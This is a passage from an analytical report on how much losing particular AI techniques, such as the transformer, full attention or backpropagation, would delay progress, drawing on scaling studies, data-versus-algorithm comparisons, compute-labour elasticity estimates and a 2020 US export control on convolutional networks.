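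The 352 is uncertain because the lines extend at least four orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and small errors in slope become large over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the transformer's and LSTM's slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The total has also changed a lot between versions of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, quotes an earlier figure of 21,400, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 gives 6,930.

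The experiment may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues used texts of 128 tokens and let the LSTM's training signal travel back through only 32 of them, which limits what it can learn about distant words. They found little literature on how to scale LSTMs and accept that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope.

Still, the finding that some gains grow with compute doesn't depend on the exact slope. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) had already divided innovations into those that need a lot of compute to help and those that don't. In its small-scale tests, the compute-dependent ones, all changes to attention, did nothing or made the model slightly worse. This makes it hard to estimate the value of an attention method from small experiments.

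*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of the idea. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the alternative, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 100 to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten under the usual assumption but doesn't change it under the alternative. The paper treats the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive. That seems too strong for experiments of this size, though they probably point in the right direction.

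### The 22,000-fold estimate

Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain a larger and better-known number. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, ran no scaling experiments of that kind. They collected published results for 231 language models, added some evaluations of their own, and fitted a scaling law in which methods improve steadily with the calendar:

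L = A/(N·e^(nt))^α + B/(D·e^(dt))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the date in years. The constants n and d measure how quickly developers get better at using parameters and data. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending a rate of this kind from 2014 to 2023 gives a factor of about 22,000.

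Ho and colleagues themselves call this a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They also estimate that the transformer itself contributed a factor of only 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a log scale, that is about 20% of the total, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found 72%.

Part of the disagreement comes from the formula Ho and colleagues used. It assumes that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every level of compute, which they estimated at 4.6%, so it can't represent a transformer whose loss falls faster as compute grows. Compute budgets also rose year after year. If the transformer's advantage grew with them, much of that growth would have been counted as progress over time, as if researchers had kept finding new methods.

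Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also questions the formula's assumption that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In practice, a developer with better methods might decide it can lead the field without an enormous dataset. Some models with little data would then do surprisingly well, so the fit would underestimate how much data matters and wrongly attribute some of its effect to progress over time.

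The error could be large. Ho and colleagues fitted a value of about 0.04 for β, while controlled experiments gave about 0.37. Since calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, Whitfill first estimates that the rate was overstated about ninefold. The rate is an exponent, so taken literally, a rate nine times lower would reduce 22,000 to about 3. But the bias could run the other way if the developers with the best methods also have the most data, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low β to the size of the models in their dataset.

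In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, lead author of the 22,000 estimate, calls this criticism a potentially devastating rebuttal and gives a much wider interval for the yearly gain, from 1.5 to 64. Ho still expects software to improve several-fold a year, because different ways of estimating the improvement agree on that, but now thinks better training data could explain most of it.

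Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study from a technology podcast, paired model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained the combinations on up to 10¹⁹ operations. Over that period, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes a factor of 3.7. Small models probably benefit more from clean data than large ones, so the ratio may not hold for the largest models. But a developer that lost an architecture would keep its datasets, so past progress that came from data isn't at risk in the way the rest is.

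The 22,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much losing any particular thing would matter. It combines the effects of data, methods and perhaps compute, and doesn't show which of them a developer could do without.

### From a gap to a delay

If the available compute grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years developers have gᵗ times as much. They make up a gap of f when gᵗ = f, so

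delay = ln f / ln g

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models. At that rate, a 352-fold gap is a delay of ln(352)/ln(4.1), or about 4.2 years. The next table adds a slower growth rate for comparison.

| Technique lost | Gap | Delay if compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Delay if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, low estimate | 2 | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |
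| Mixture of experts, tested at about 10²² operations | 7 | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Transformer at 2017 compute, back to the LSTM | 77 | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Transformer at 2023 compute, back to the LSTM | 352 | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| The same, with well-balanced models | 1,300 | 5.1 years | 10.3 years |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the gap, errors in the gap change the delay fairly little. Raising the gap from 352 to 1,300 nearly quadruples the compute a developer needs but adds less than a year to the delay. The two rows for mixture of experts differ because Gundlach and colleagues took a constant factor of 2 from older studies, while Tian and colleagues later measured a factor of about 7 in a larger test.

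When the gap depends on scale, the delay also grows. If the later models are well balanced, it rises from 3.1 years in 2017 to 5.1 in 2023, or about four months per calendar year. The slopes give a similar result. The LSTM's slope is about three quarters of the early transformer's, so if compute grew at the same rate, developers restricted to LSTMs would progress at about three quarters of the speed and never catch up.

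The formula assumes that investment would have grown just as fast without the technique, which is hard to believe for the larger gaps. Companies bought so much compute because the models it produced were worth paying for. If the models of 2020 had been as weak as those of 2016, investors might well have spent less. Growth by a factor of 2 a year instead of 4.1 would roughly double every delay in the table. The assumption is much safer for a gap of 2, since few companies would change their plans over a six-month delay.

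The formula errs in the other direction by leaving out any improvements to the older method while compute catches up. Researchers would almost certainly make some over four or five years.

### Choosing the alternative

How hard the transformer looks to replace depends on the alternative. It looks very hard to replace with the 1997 LSTM, which is supposedly hundreds of times less efficient at the 2023 compute budget. But Beck and colleagues found that the xLSTM had lower next-token loss than the transformer at every budget they tested, the largest of which was more than six times that 2023 budget. If the xLSTM is the replacement, there is no gap to make up, so a lack of compute causes no delay.

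These results don't contradict each other. Gundlach and colleagues left out the xLSTM and other later variants because they wanted a baseline from before the transformer. They also show that measured progress depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all relative to dense transformers, because the researchers assume a constant factor of 2 between mixture-of-experts and dense transformers.

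So the figure of 352 measures only how far behind a developer would be in 2023 if recurrent networks had not improved since 2017. But they would have improved, because without the transformer, the thousands of people who spent the following years working on it would have developed other methods. Measuring how much the transformer contributed would require comparing it with the best method that the same effort would have produced.

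Nobody can observe that method, because there has only been one history. The xLSTM is a stand-in for it, but may not be a good one. Researchers put far less work into it than into the transformer, so with equal effort recurrent networks might have surpassed the xLSTM or reached its level years earlier. But its designers could also learn from the transformer. The xLSTM alternates memory layers with feed-forward layers as a transformer does, and Beck and colleagues trained it on datasets and with methods mostly developed for transformers. Without these, researchers might have taken longer to develop a good recurrent model.

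Forethought gives a reason to expect a shorter delay. If nobody had thought of the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold, and researchers could hardly miss a difference that big. More generally, a method with a steep scaling line gets easier to notice as budgets grow. But someone has to try the method on a large budget first, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* suggests that small trials of such methods can look like failures.

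A forecaster can at least put limits on the effect of losing a technique. Comparing the technique with the method it replaced, as researchers left it, gives a pessimistic estimate of the gap, and comparing it with the best alternative that now exists gives an optimistic one. Even in hindsight, these limits are very far apart for the transformer's effect on loss at 2023 compute. The gap is a factor of between about 1 and 1,300, and the delay is between zero and five years.

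The range is much narrower if full attention is lost in 2027. The xLSTM, Mamba-3 and Kimi Delta Attention already exist, so a developer would start from them instead of the LSTM, and it no longer matters how much of their design derives from the transformer. The relevant gap is between today's leading models and today's best alternative, plus whatever the alternative lacks in tuning at the largest scale. Measured by model loss, this gap is probably small, perhaps less than 2, although the published comparisons stop well short of the largest training runs.

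Particular capabilities can lag as well as loss. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain can be undefined at some levels of performance, because a method that stops improving before reaching them would need infinite compute to get there. Exact recall from long texts may be an example for recurrent layers, because their state has a fixed size. A forecaster should therefore estimate the delay for the specific capability being forecast. Dropping full attention might delay a chatbot by a few months and an assistant that quotes accurately from a million-token archive by much longer.

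### The cost of switching

Even a substitute with a gap of 1 takes time to adopt. Developers have to write fast code for it, find training settings that work, adapt the software that serves users and train a new model. They can do much of this while waiting for compute to grow, so the total delay lies between the longer of the two waits and their sum.

When a lost technique has a close substitute, engineering will probably account for most of the delay. Compute growth makes up a 1.5-fold gap in only about three and a half months. Software problems can easily last longer than that, and immature software was partly or possibly why MiniMax and IBM both moved back from hybrids to full attention. A forecaster who uses only the formula will tend to underestimate the delay for techniques with good substitutes.

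Converting a trained transformer into a hybrid, as in the earlier example with a 4-billion-parameter model, can save much of this time. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, a paper from Amazon, do it with models of up to 32 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. They work out which attention layers the model can most easily do without.
2. They put recurrent layers in those places and copy over the attention layers' weights as a starting point. The rest of the network stays as it was.
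3. They train each recurrent layer to imitate the attention layer it replaces.
4. They train the whole model on next-token prediction.

Copying the weights helps because attention and recurrent layers are so closely related that a transformer's weights already contain useful information about what to store and what to look up.

The original 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The conversion used fewer than 150 billion, or about 0.4% as many. It took roughly 7 × 10²¹ operations, compared with roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ for the original training.

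At 32 billion parameters, the converted hybrid model scored 3.8 points higher than the original transformer on reasoning tests. This gain seems to come from the extra training, because the transformer scored within about 1% of the hybrid once it had received the same training. The hybrid needs roughly half as much memory for its cache and generates text up to 2.3 times as fast with long inputs.

Conversion also makes it easier to find out which substitute is best. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested three recurrent layers separately in the same model, with the same data and settings. On long-context reasoning, a newer layer called Gated KalmaNet did best, followed by Gated DeltaNet and then Mamba-2. All three beat sliding-window attention by at least 5.5% on long-context tests, even when the window's cache was two to four times the size of the recurrent state. A developer worried about losing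 full attention could run tests like these years in advance. The ranking might be different for models trained from scratch, since a layer that imitates attention well isn't necessarily the best at learning on its own.

However, half of the layers in these models still use full attention, so the method only reduces the dependence on attention. Most conversion work has the same limitation. *Zebra-Llama* describes hybrids of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that combine state-space layers with the compressed attention used in K3. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on choosing which layers should keep full attention. Its method gives each layer a dial between its original attention and a linear replacement, then adjusts all the dials together on texts with hidden passkeys the model must find, with a penalty for using full attention. The layers whose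 dials stay closest to full attention keep it. This takes about 20 million tokens, while some earlier methods needed 20 billion or more.

A group at Apple has removed attention altogether, but in a much smaller model. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion parameters. Earlier attempts to turn transformers directly into Mamba models had lost much of the original's performance, so they first trained a version with linear attention to imitate the transformer, then used that version to set up and train a modified Mamba model. After 10 billion tokens of training, the result had a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original. They report that most other test results held up too, with some gaps on tasks that depend on recall.

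All of these methods must start from a trained transformer, so how much they help depends on how full attention is lost. If it only becomes too expensive to run on long texts, developers can keep training transformers and convert each one before release, at a small extra cost. If they can no longer train with full attention at all, they can still convert their existing transformers and keep roughly their current capabilities. To go beyond those, they would have to train the substitute from scratch, and the full gap would apply.

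## Inputs that all the substitutes share

The delays in the previous section are all based on compute continuing to grow. If it grows 4.1-fold a year, a developer makes up a 1.5-fold gap in about three and a half months. If it grows by 10% a year, the same gap takes more than four years. Changing the architecture doesn't solve the problem of slow compute growth, because the revived methods need the same inputs as the transformer.

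The 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 hybrid and Olmo Hybrid were each trained on between 2.3 and 6 trillion tokens of text. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, each run took between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The substitutes also need chips built for matrix multiplication, so the hardware lottery applies to them too, and they all learn by backpropagation and gradient descent.

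Some substitutes need a little less of one input. Olmo Hybrid needed less text, and mixture of experts needs less arithmetic but more memory. At recent growth rates, however, a 1.5-fold saving in compute delays a shortage by only a few months.

### Compute for using and finding better methods

When a method's gain grows with compute, a limit on compute also limits the gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, over the period they studied, algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient for a typical 2023 compute budget, but may have become only about 20 times more efficient for a budget of 10¹⁶ operations. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved by a factor of 32 in ten years.

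Forethought, a research organisation, used an earlier version of the same study to estimate how fast methods would have improved with no growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain comes from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

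A limit on compute can also prevent researchers from noticing a better method. Suppose an invented method has a steeper scaling line than the current one but starts out worse:

| Compute the current method uses | Compute the new method needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ |
| 10²² | 10²¹ |

A researcher limited to 10¹⁸ operations per experiment would see the new method do worse every time. They could still find signs that it would win at larger scale by running several small experiments and comparing the slopes, but extrapolating a slope that far is unreliable. Bigger experiments make such a method easier to notice, and Forethought suggests that bigger experiments partly replace "research taste", the ability to guess which ideas will work.

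The best evidence that small experiments are enough comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total operations used by the experiments in the original paper and the combined speed of the chips that ran them, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An H100 chip runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

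| Innovation | Operations | Chip speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMS normalisation (2019) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, which splits training over many chips (2020) | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

A quarter of the innovations used negligible compute, in several cases because they produce exactly the same result as an existing method, but more efficiently, so checking them doesn't take a full training run. Barnett found that limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 papers, as would limiting them to eight H100s. The transformer's developers used hardware about 1% as fast as those eight H100s.

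Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers under a cap could also have adapted, for example by stopping unpromising experiments earlier, so the count may overstate a cap's effect.

But the count leaves out a lot of compute, because it covers only the published experiments behind successful ideas, and not failures, earlier work that those ideas built on, or later tests at large scale. MiniMax's developers noticed their hybrids' weakness in multi-step reasoning only in larger models, so a small test would have missed it. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, although Gundlach and colleagues credit one of them with most of the gain.

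That innovation, the transformer, doesn't settle the question, because its advantage was already large at 2017 compute budgets and a small experiment could reveal it. The next important method may need a larger experiment. In Barnett's data, the operations used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, leaving out the innovations that used almost none. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. A forecaster can expect modest compute to be enough for many small improvements and for adapting known substitutes, but should be much less confident that it is enough to discover methods whose gains appear only at large scale.

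### Whether data explains most of the progress

Epoch AI defines software progress as reaching the same capability with less training compute, through better algorithms or better data. It considers the common name "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. If most of the progress came from data, architectures would be easy to replace and a shortage of good text would be much more serious.

*The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), a short essay by an OpenAI employee, is an early statement of this view. After training many generative models, jbetker noticed that different designs trained on the same dataset for long enough ended up behaving almost identically. For instance, large convolutional image generators produced the same images as transformer-based ones. jbetker concludes that the dataset determines a model's behaviour, and that architecture and training settings only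 affect how efficiently the model uses compute to approximate the dataset.

The essay gives no measurements, and its claim applies only to models trained for long enough. Two designs might eventually reach the same performance even if one needs 100 times more compute, and a compute-equivalent gain measures that difference. At realistic amounts of training, designs also differ in what they can do. When von Oswald and colleagues trained models of equal size on the same data, the xLSTM recalled facts much less accurately than the transformer.

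The factors of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model recipes in the previous section come from measurements in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset resembled that text. Their recipes ran from GPT-2's in 2019 to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their oldest dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on far more of the web, and a trained classifier selected the useful pages.

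The data and model improvements hardly interacted. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. This suggests that better data would keep most of its benefit after a change of architecture. However, all of the recipes were for transformers, so the experiment doesn't show that the same holds for recurrent models.

The result also depends on the starting date. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch from the LSTM, the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. It also leaves out mixture of experts, because OLMo 2 is dense. Tian and colleagues' formula implies that experts give a gain of about 4 at 10¹⁹ operations. Multiplying that by 3.7 gives about 15, slightly more than the factor for data, although separate gains often overlap. So data mattered more than the refinements to dense transformers in those years, but the experiment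 doesn't show that it mattered more than architecture in general.

Patel and Han themselves think that compute efficiency is the wrong way to value most work on models. They say this work mainly made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping gradients from exploding and fitting the computation into the chips' memory. Experiments with at most 10¹⁹ operations are too small to show that benefit. Patel and Han also explain why careful data selection may help large models less. Strict filtering leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than training on more text of lower quality.

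Tests at larger scale suggest a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. The team behind it claims a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other. Even *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reports signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more than they did in 2022–2024. Its examples include DeepSeek's compressed attention and Muon, an optimiser that was starting to replace a variant of Adam.

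The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in 2026, after the period that Patel and Han studied. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The loss figures alone can't show whether data, model design or compute was responsible. The shares of 2019–2025 may no longer apply.

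If new human text runs short, developers will need to create data instead of collecting it. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, meaning text written by models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages will slow progress without stopping it. One reason is that researchers can use the same text in every experiment, so testing more ideas doesn't require more text. Another is that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from automatic checks of its answers, can already produce examples better than human ones. But Forethought expects improvement to get harder once data surpasses what top human experts can produce, because developers then can't just extract existing expertise.

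The same article describes a problem that applies directly to changing architectures. AI systems that help with research were trained on millions of human-written explanations and code files about the transformer. A new technique has no such literature, so these systems would initially be worse at using it. The problem should be smaller for a revived method than for a design nobody has tried, since people have written about LSTMs, for example, for nearly 30 years.

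### Training without backpropagation

Backpropagation is the input with the least tested alternatives. The most advanced is evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s. The program makes many copies of a model, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

w ← w + η·(s₁ε₁ + s₂ε₂ + … + sₙεₙ)/n

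Here εᵢ is the random change to copy i, sᵢ is that copy's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, and η sets the step size.

To see why this works, suppose a model has one weight, set to 3, the best value is 5, and the score is minus the squared distance from 5. A copy at 3.1 scores −3.61 and a copy at 2.9 scores −4.41. The difference of 0.80 over a distance of 0.2 gives a slope of 4, which is also the exact slope at 3. Evolution strategies therefore still follow an estimate of the gradient, which they obtain by running the model forwards and comparing results. With a billion weights, each random change tests only one direction out of a billion, so the estimate is very noisy unless there are many copies.

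The method needs only scores, so it can train models that backpropagation can't, such as networks with the perceptron's hard thresholds. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to train a model on the relation between its answer to a question and its answer when asked whether it knows the answer to that question. Ordinary training handles the two questions as separate inputs and can't calculate a gradient across them.

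Until recently, evolution strategies mostly worked on networks with millions of weights. Researchers have now used them to fine-tune every weight in language models that have several billion of them. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that a 2025 version by Qiu and colleagues outperformed GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. But that result came mostly from one dataset, and Qiu and colleagues didn't thoroughly check whether the models got worse at other things. The 2026 study did, and its main finding was that models lose earlier abilities as they learn the new task.

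Fine-tuning also starts from a model that backpropagation has already trained. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) instead trains a recurrent language model from scratch, using 8-bit whole numbers for its arithmetic. Its runs used from 2 to 1,048,576 copies of the model. Storing a full set of changes for each copy would take too much memory, so the method builds each copy's changes from a few short lists of numbers. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, two lists of 1,000 numbers can replace a million separate values. With many copies, this made training more than 100 times faster than with earlier versions of evolution strategies.

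The largest of those experiments used 16 texts per update. If each copy read just one text, an update would take over a million forward runs. Backpropagation on 16 texts takes about as much arithmetic as 48 forward runs, since the backward pass takes roughly twice as much as the forward pass. The updates aren't equally good, and 8-bit arithmetic takes less computing power, so this comparison doesn't measure a compute-equivalent gain. But it suggests that a developer who pretrained without backpropagation would need far more compute, which is another of the shared inputs.

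Other forward-only methods seem to be further behind. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. He tested it on small image tasks, and there appears to be no comparable result for a large language model. For pretraining, backpropagation has no latent substitute whose cost a forecaster could estimate with any confidence. But backpropagation is a published algorithm that needs no scarce material, so a shortage of it is much harder to imagine than a shortage of chips or text.

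### How far one input can replace another

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, a company that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per worker. If σ is close to 0, it will hardly change the mix, because each input is of little use without the other. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

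A standard formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) turns this into output. For research compute K and research labour L, the research effort F is

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ sets the weight on compute. Suppose γ is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and compute is then halved. With σ at 2, the inner exponent is 0.5, so compute contributes √0.5, or 0.707. The average of 0.707 and 1 is 0.854, and squaring it gives an output of 0.73. With σ at 0.2, the inner exponent is −4, so compute contributes 0.5⁻⁴, or 16. The average of 16 and 1 is 8.5, and raising it to the power −1/4 gives an output of 0.59.

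| Elasticity σ | Compute halved | Compute cut to a tenth | Compute unchanged, labour multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 43% | 266 times |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2.0 times |
| 0.2 | 59% | 12% | 1.2 times |

For a mild shortage, the elasticity makes little difference. It matters a great deal for a severe one, and even more if AI systems supply a huge amount of research labour while compute stays fixed. (For σ = 1, the table uses the formula's limiting form, K^γ·L^(1−γ).)

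In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 with one version of the model and −0.10 with another. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Compute and labour are therefore either easy to substitute for each other, as in the first estimate, or almost useless without each other, as in the second.

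The two versions conflict because they use different inputs. The first uses the raw amount of research compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought much more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. The second uses the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Labour's share of spending still fell, which suggests that companies couldn't easily use people in place of the experiments.

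The data don't show which of these versions is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements, when compute prices are calculated differently.

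Work from 2026 hasn't settled the number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1, but between different research tasks, and leaves the role of experiment compute to later research. More direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

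If extra AI labour doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in training compute, labour and compute can't be perfect complements. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts this but points out that there could still be a ceiling at several times the current pace. For example, if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weights, adding labour alone could at most double research effort. A lower weight on compute would raise that ceiling.

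Research compute, which is used to run experiments, is also distinct from training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more research compute for them. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so σ is 1. In that model, doubling the pace of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if research compute doubled too. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The same exponents imply that halving research compute, with labour unchanged, would cut the pace by about 27%, whichever architecture the researchers were working on.

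## Rules and controls aimed at particular techniques

A government can also deliberately restrict a technique by naming it in a rule. Such a rule works only while no other method does the same job. A small American export control from 2020 is a useful test because it named deep convolutional neural networks shortly before transformers began to overtake convolution in image recognition.

### The 2020 rule on satellite-image software

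The US Department of Commerce controls exports of sensitive goods and software. On 6 January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) took effect. From then on, exporters needed a licence to send one kind of software to any country except Canada. The rule covered software "specially designed" to train a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network" that would analyse two kinds of data automatically: geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, and point clouds, which are digital models of a surface. The software also had to do all of the following:

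1. give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house
2. adjust those examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation
3. train a deep convolutional network to detect the object
4. find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern

Software that lacked any one of these fell outside the rule. Lawyers at Akin Gump, in *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), described it as the first export control on civilian technology with military uses to name a kind of AI software. They complained that the regulations didn't define "geospatial" and that nobody had explained what a rotational pattern was. The rule also required a company in the United States to have a licence to show the source code to a foreign employee on a work visa, even if that employee had written it.

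The control was temporary from the start, using a holding category for items that might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage but weren't yet on the regular control list. A listing there lasts a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security can renew it twice, provided that the government has proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) renewed the control once, and its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended it to 6 January 2023. According to the second renewal, progress abroad was slow because the pandemic kept Wassenaar from formally meeting in 2020 and left too little time for the proposal in 2021.

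To keep the control after that, a senior official had to publish a finding that it served national security or foreign policy. No such finding seems to exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own table still gives January 2023 as the date the software leaves the category. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulation checked in June 2026, lists no amendment to that table after January 2022. The table still includes the software, but this doesn't show that the control is in force, because it also includes an epoxy whose date passed in 2016. The software does not appear among the changed entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023) either. So the control very probably lapsed after three years, without Wassenaar ever adopting it.

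By then other architectures could detect objects in aerial images. The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, cuts an image into patches and compares them by attention. The first transformer detectors for aerial images still relied on convolution. *Oriented Object Detection with Transformer* (2021) describes a detector that was competitive with the best of its time on DOTA, a standard collection of aerial images, but used a convolutional network to extract features. In September 2022, while the control was in force, *Transformers in Remote Sensing* reported that most recent methods had similar accuracy on DOTA, with a slight advantage for those that used a transformer to extract features. In one detector, replacing the convolutional feature extractor with a transformer raised the score from 75.97 to 77.63.

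The results soon favoured transformers more clearly. In January 2023, the month the control expired, Wang and Tien (2023) reported in *Aerial Image Object Detection With Vision Transformer Detector (ViTDet)* that a transformer beat its convolutional counterparts by up to 17% in average precision when drawing upright boxes around objects. With rotated boxes, it was only competitive. Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues (2025) then trained 11 detectors on three collections of satellite and aerial images for *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*. The table gives the best F1 scores, which combine the share of objects found with the share of detections that were correct.

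| Image collection | Best convolutional detector | Best transformer detector |
|---|---|---|
| RarePlanes (7 aircraft types) | 77.1 | 81.7 |
| DOTA (16 object types) | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| xView (60 object types) | 33.6 | 34.0 |

Switching to a transformer did not require a larger model or slower training. Swin, the transformer that scored highest on RarePlanes and xView, has less than half as many parameters as the best convolutional detector and processed slightly more images per second in training. But developers had to choose the right transformer, because the plain vision transformer came last on RarePlanes, with a score of 52.9.

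It's less clear that these detectors would have escaped the rule. Hurt and colleagues count a model as a transformer if any of its stages uses one, and their Swin detector passes its features to a detection stage built with convolutions. An official could have argued that such a program still trains a deep convolutional network, since the rule didn't specify how much convolution a network needed to qualify.

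There is also no sign that anyone changed architecture because of the rule. Researchers moved to transformers for accuracy, and US export rules mostly exempt published software. But the capability that worried the government didn't depend on the architecture the rule named. A rule covering transformers would have had the same gap, because convolutional networks later matched them on ImageNet with comparable compute.

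### The EU's change from a list to a function

The European Union also began with a list of techniques. In the Commission's draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an AI system was software developed with at least one technique from an annex. That annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge, such as expert systems
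- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

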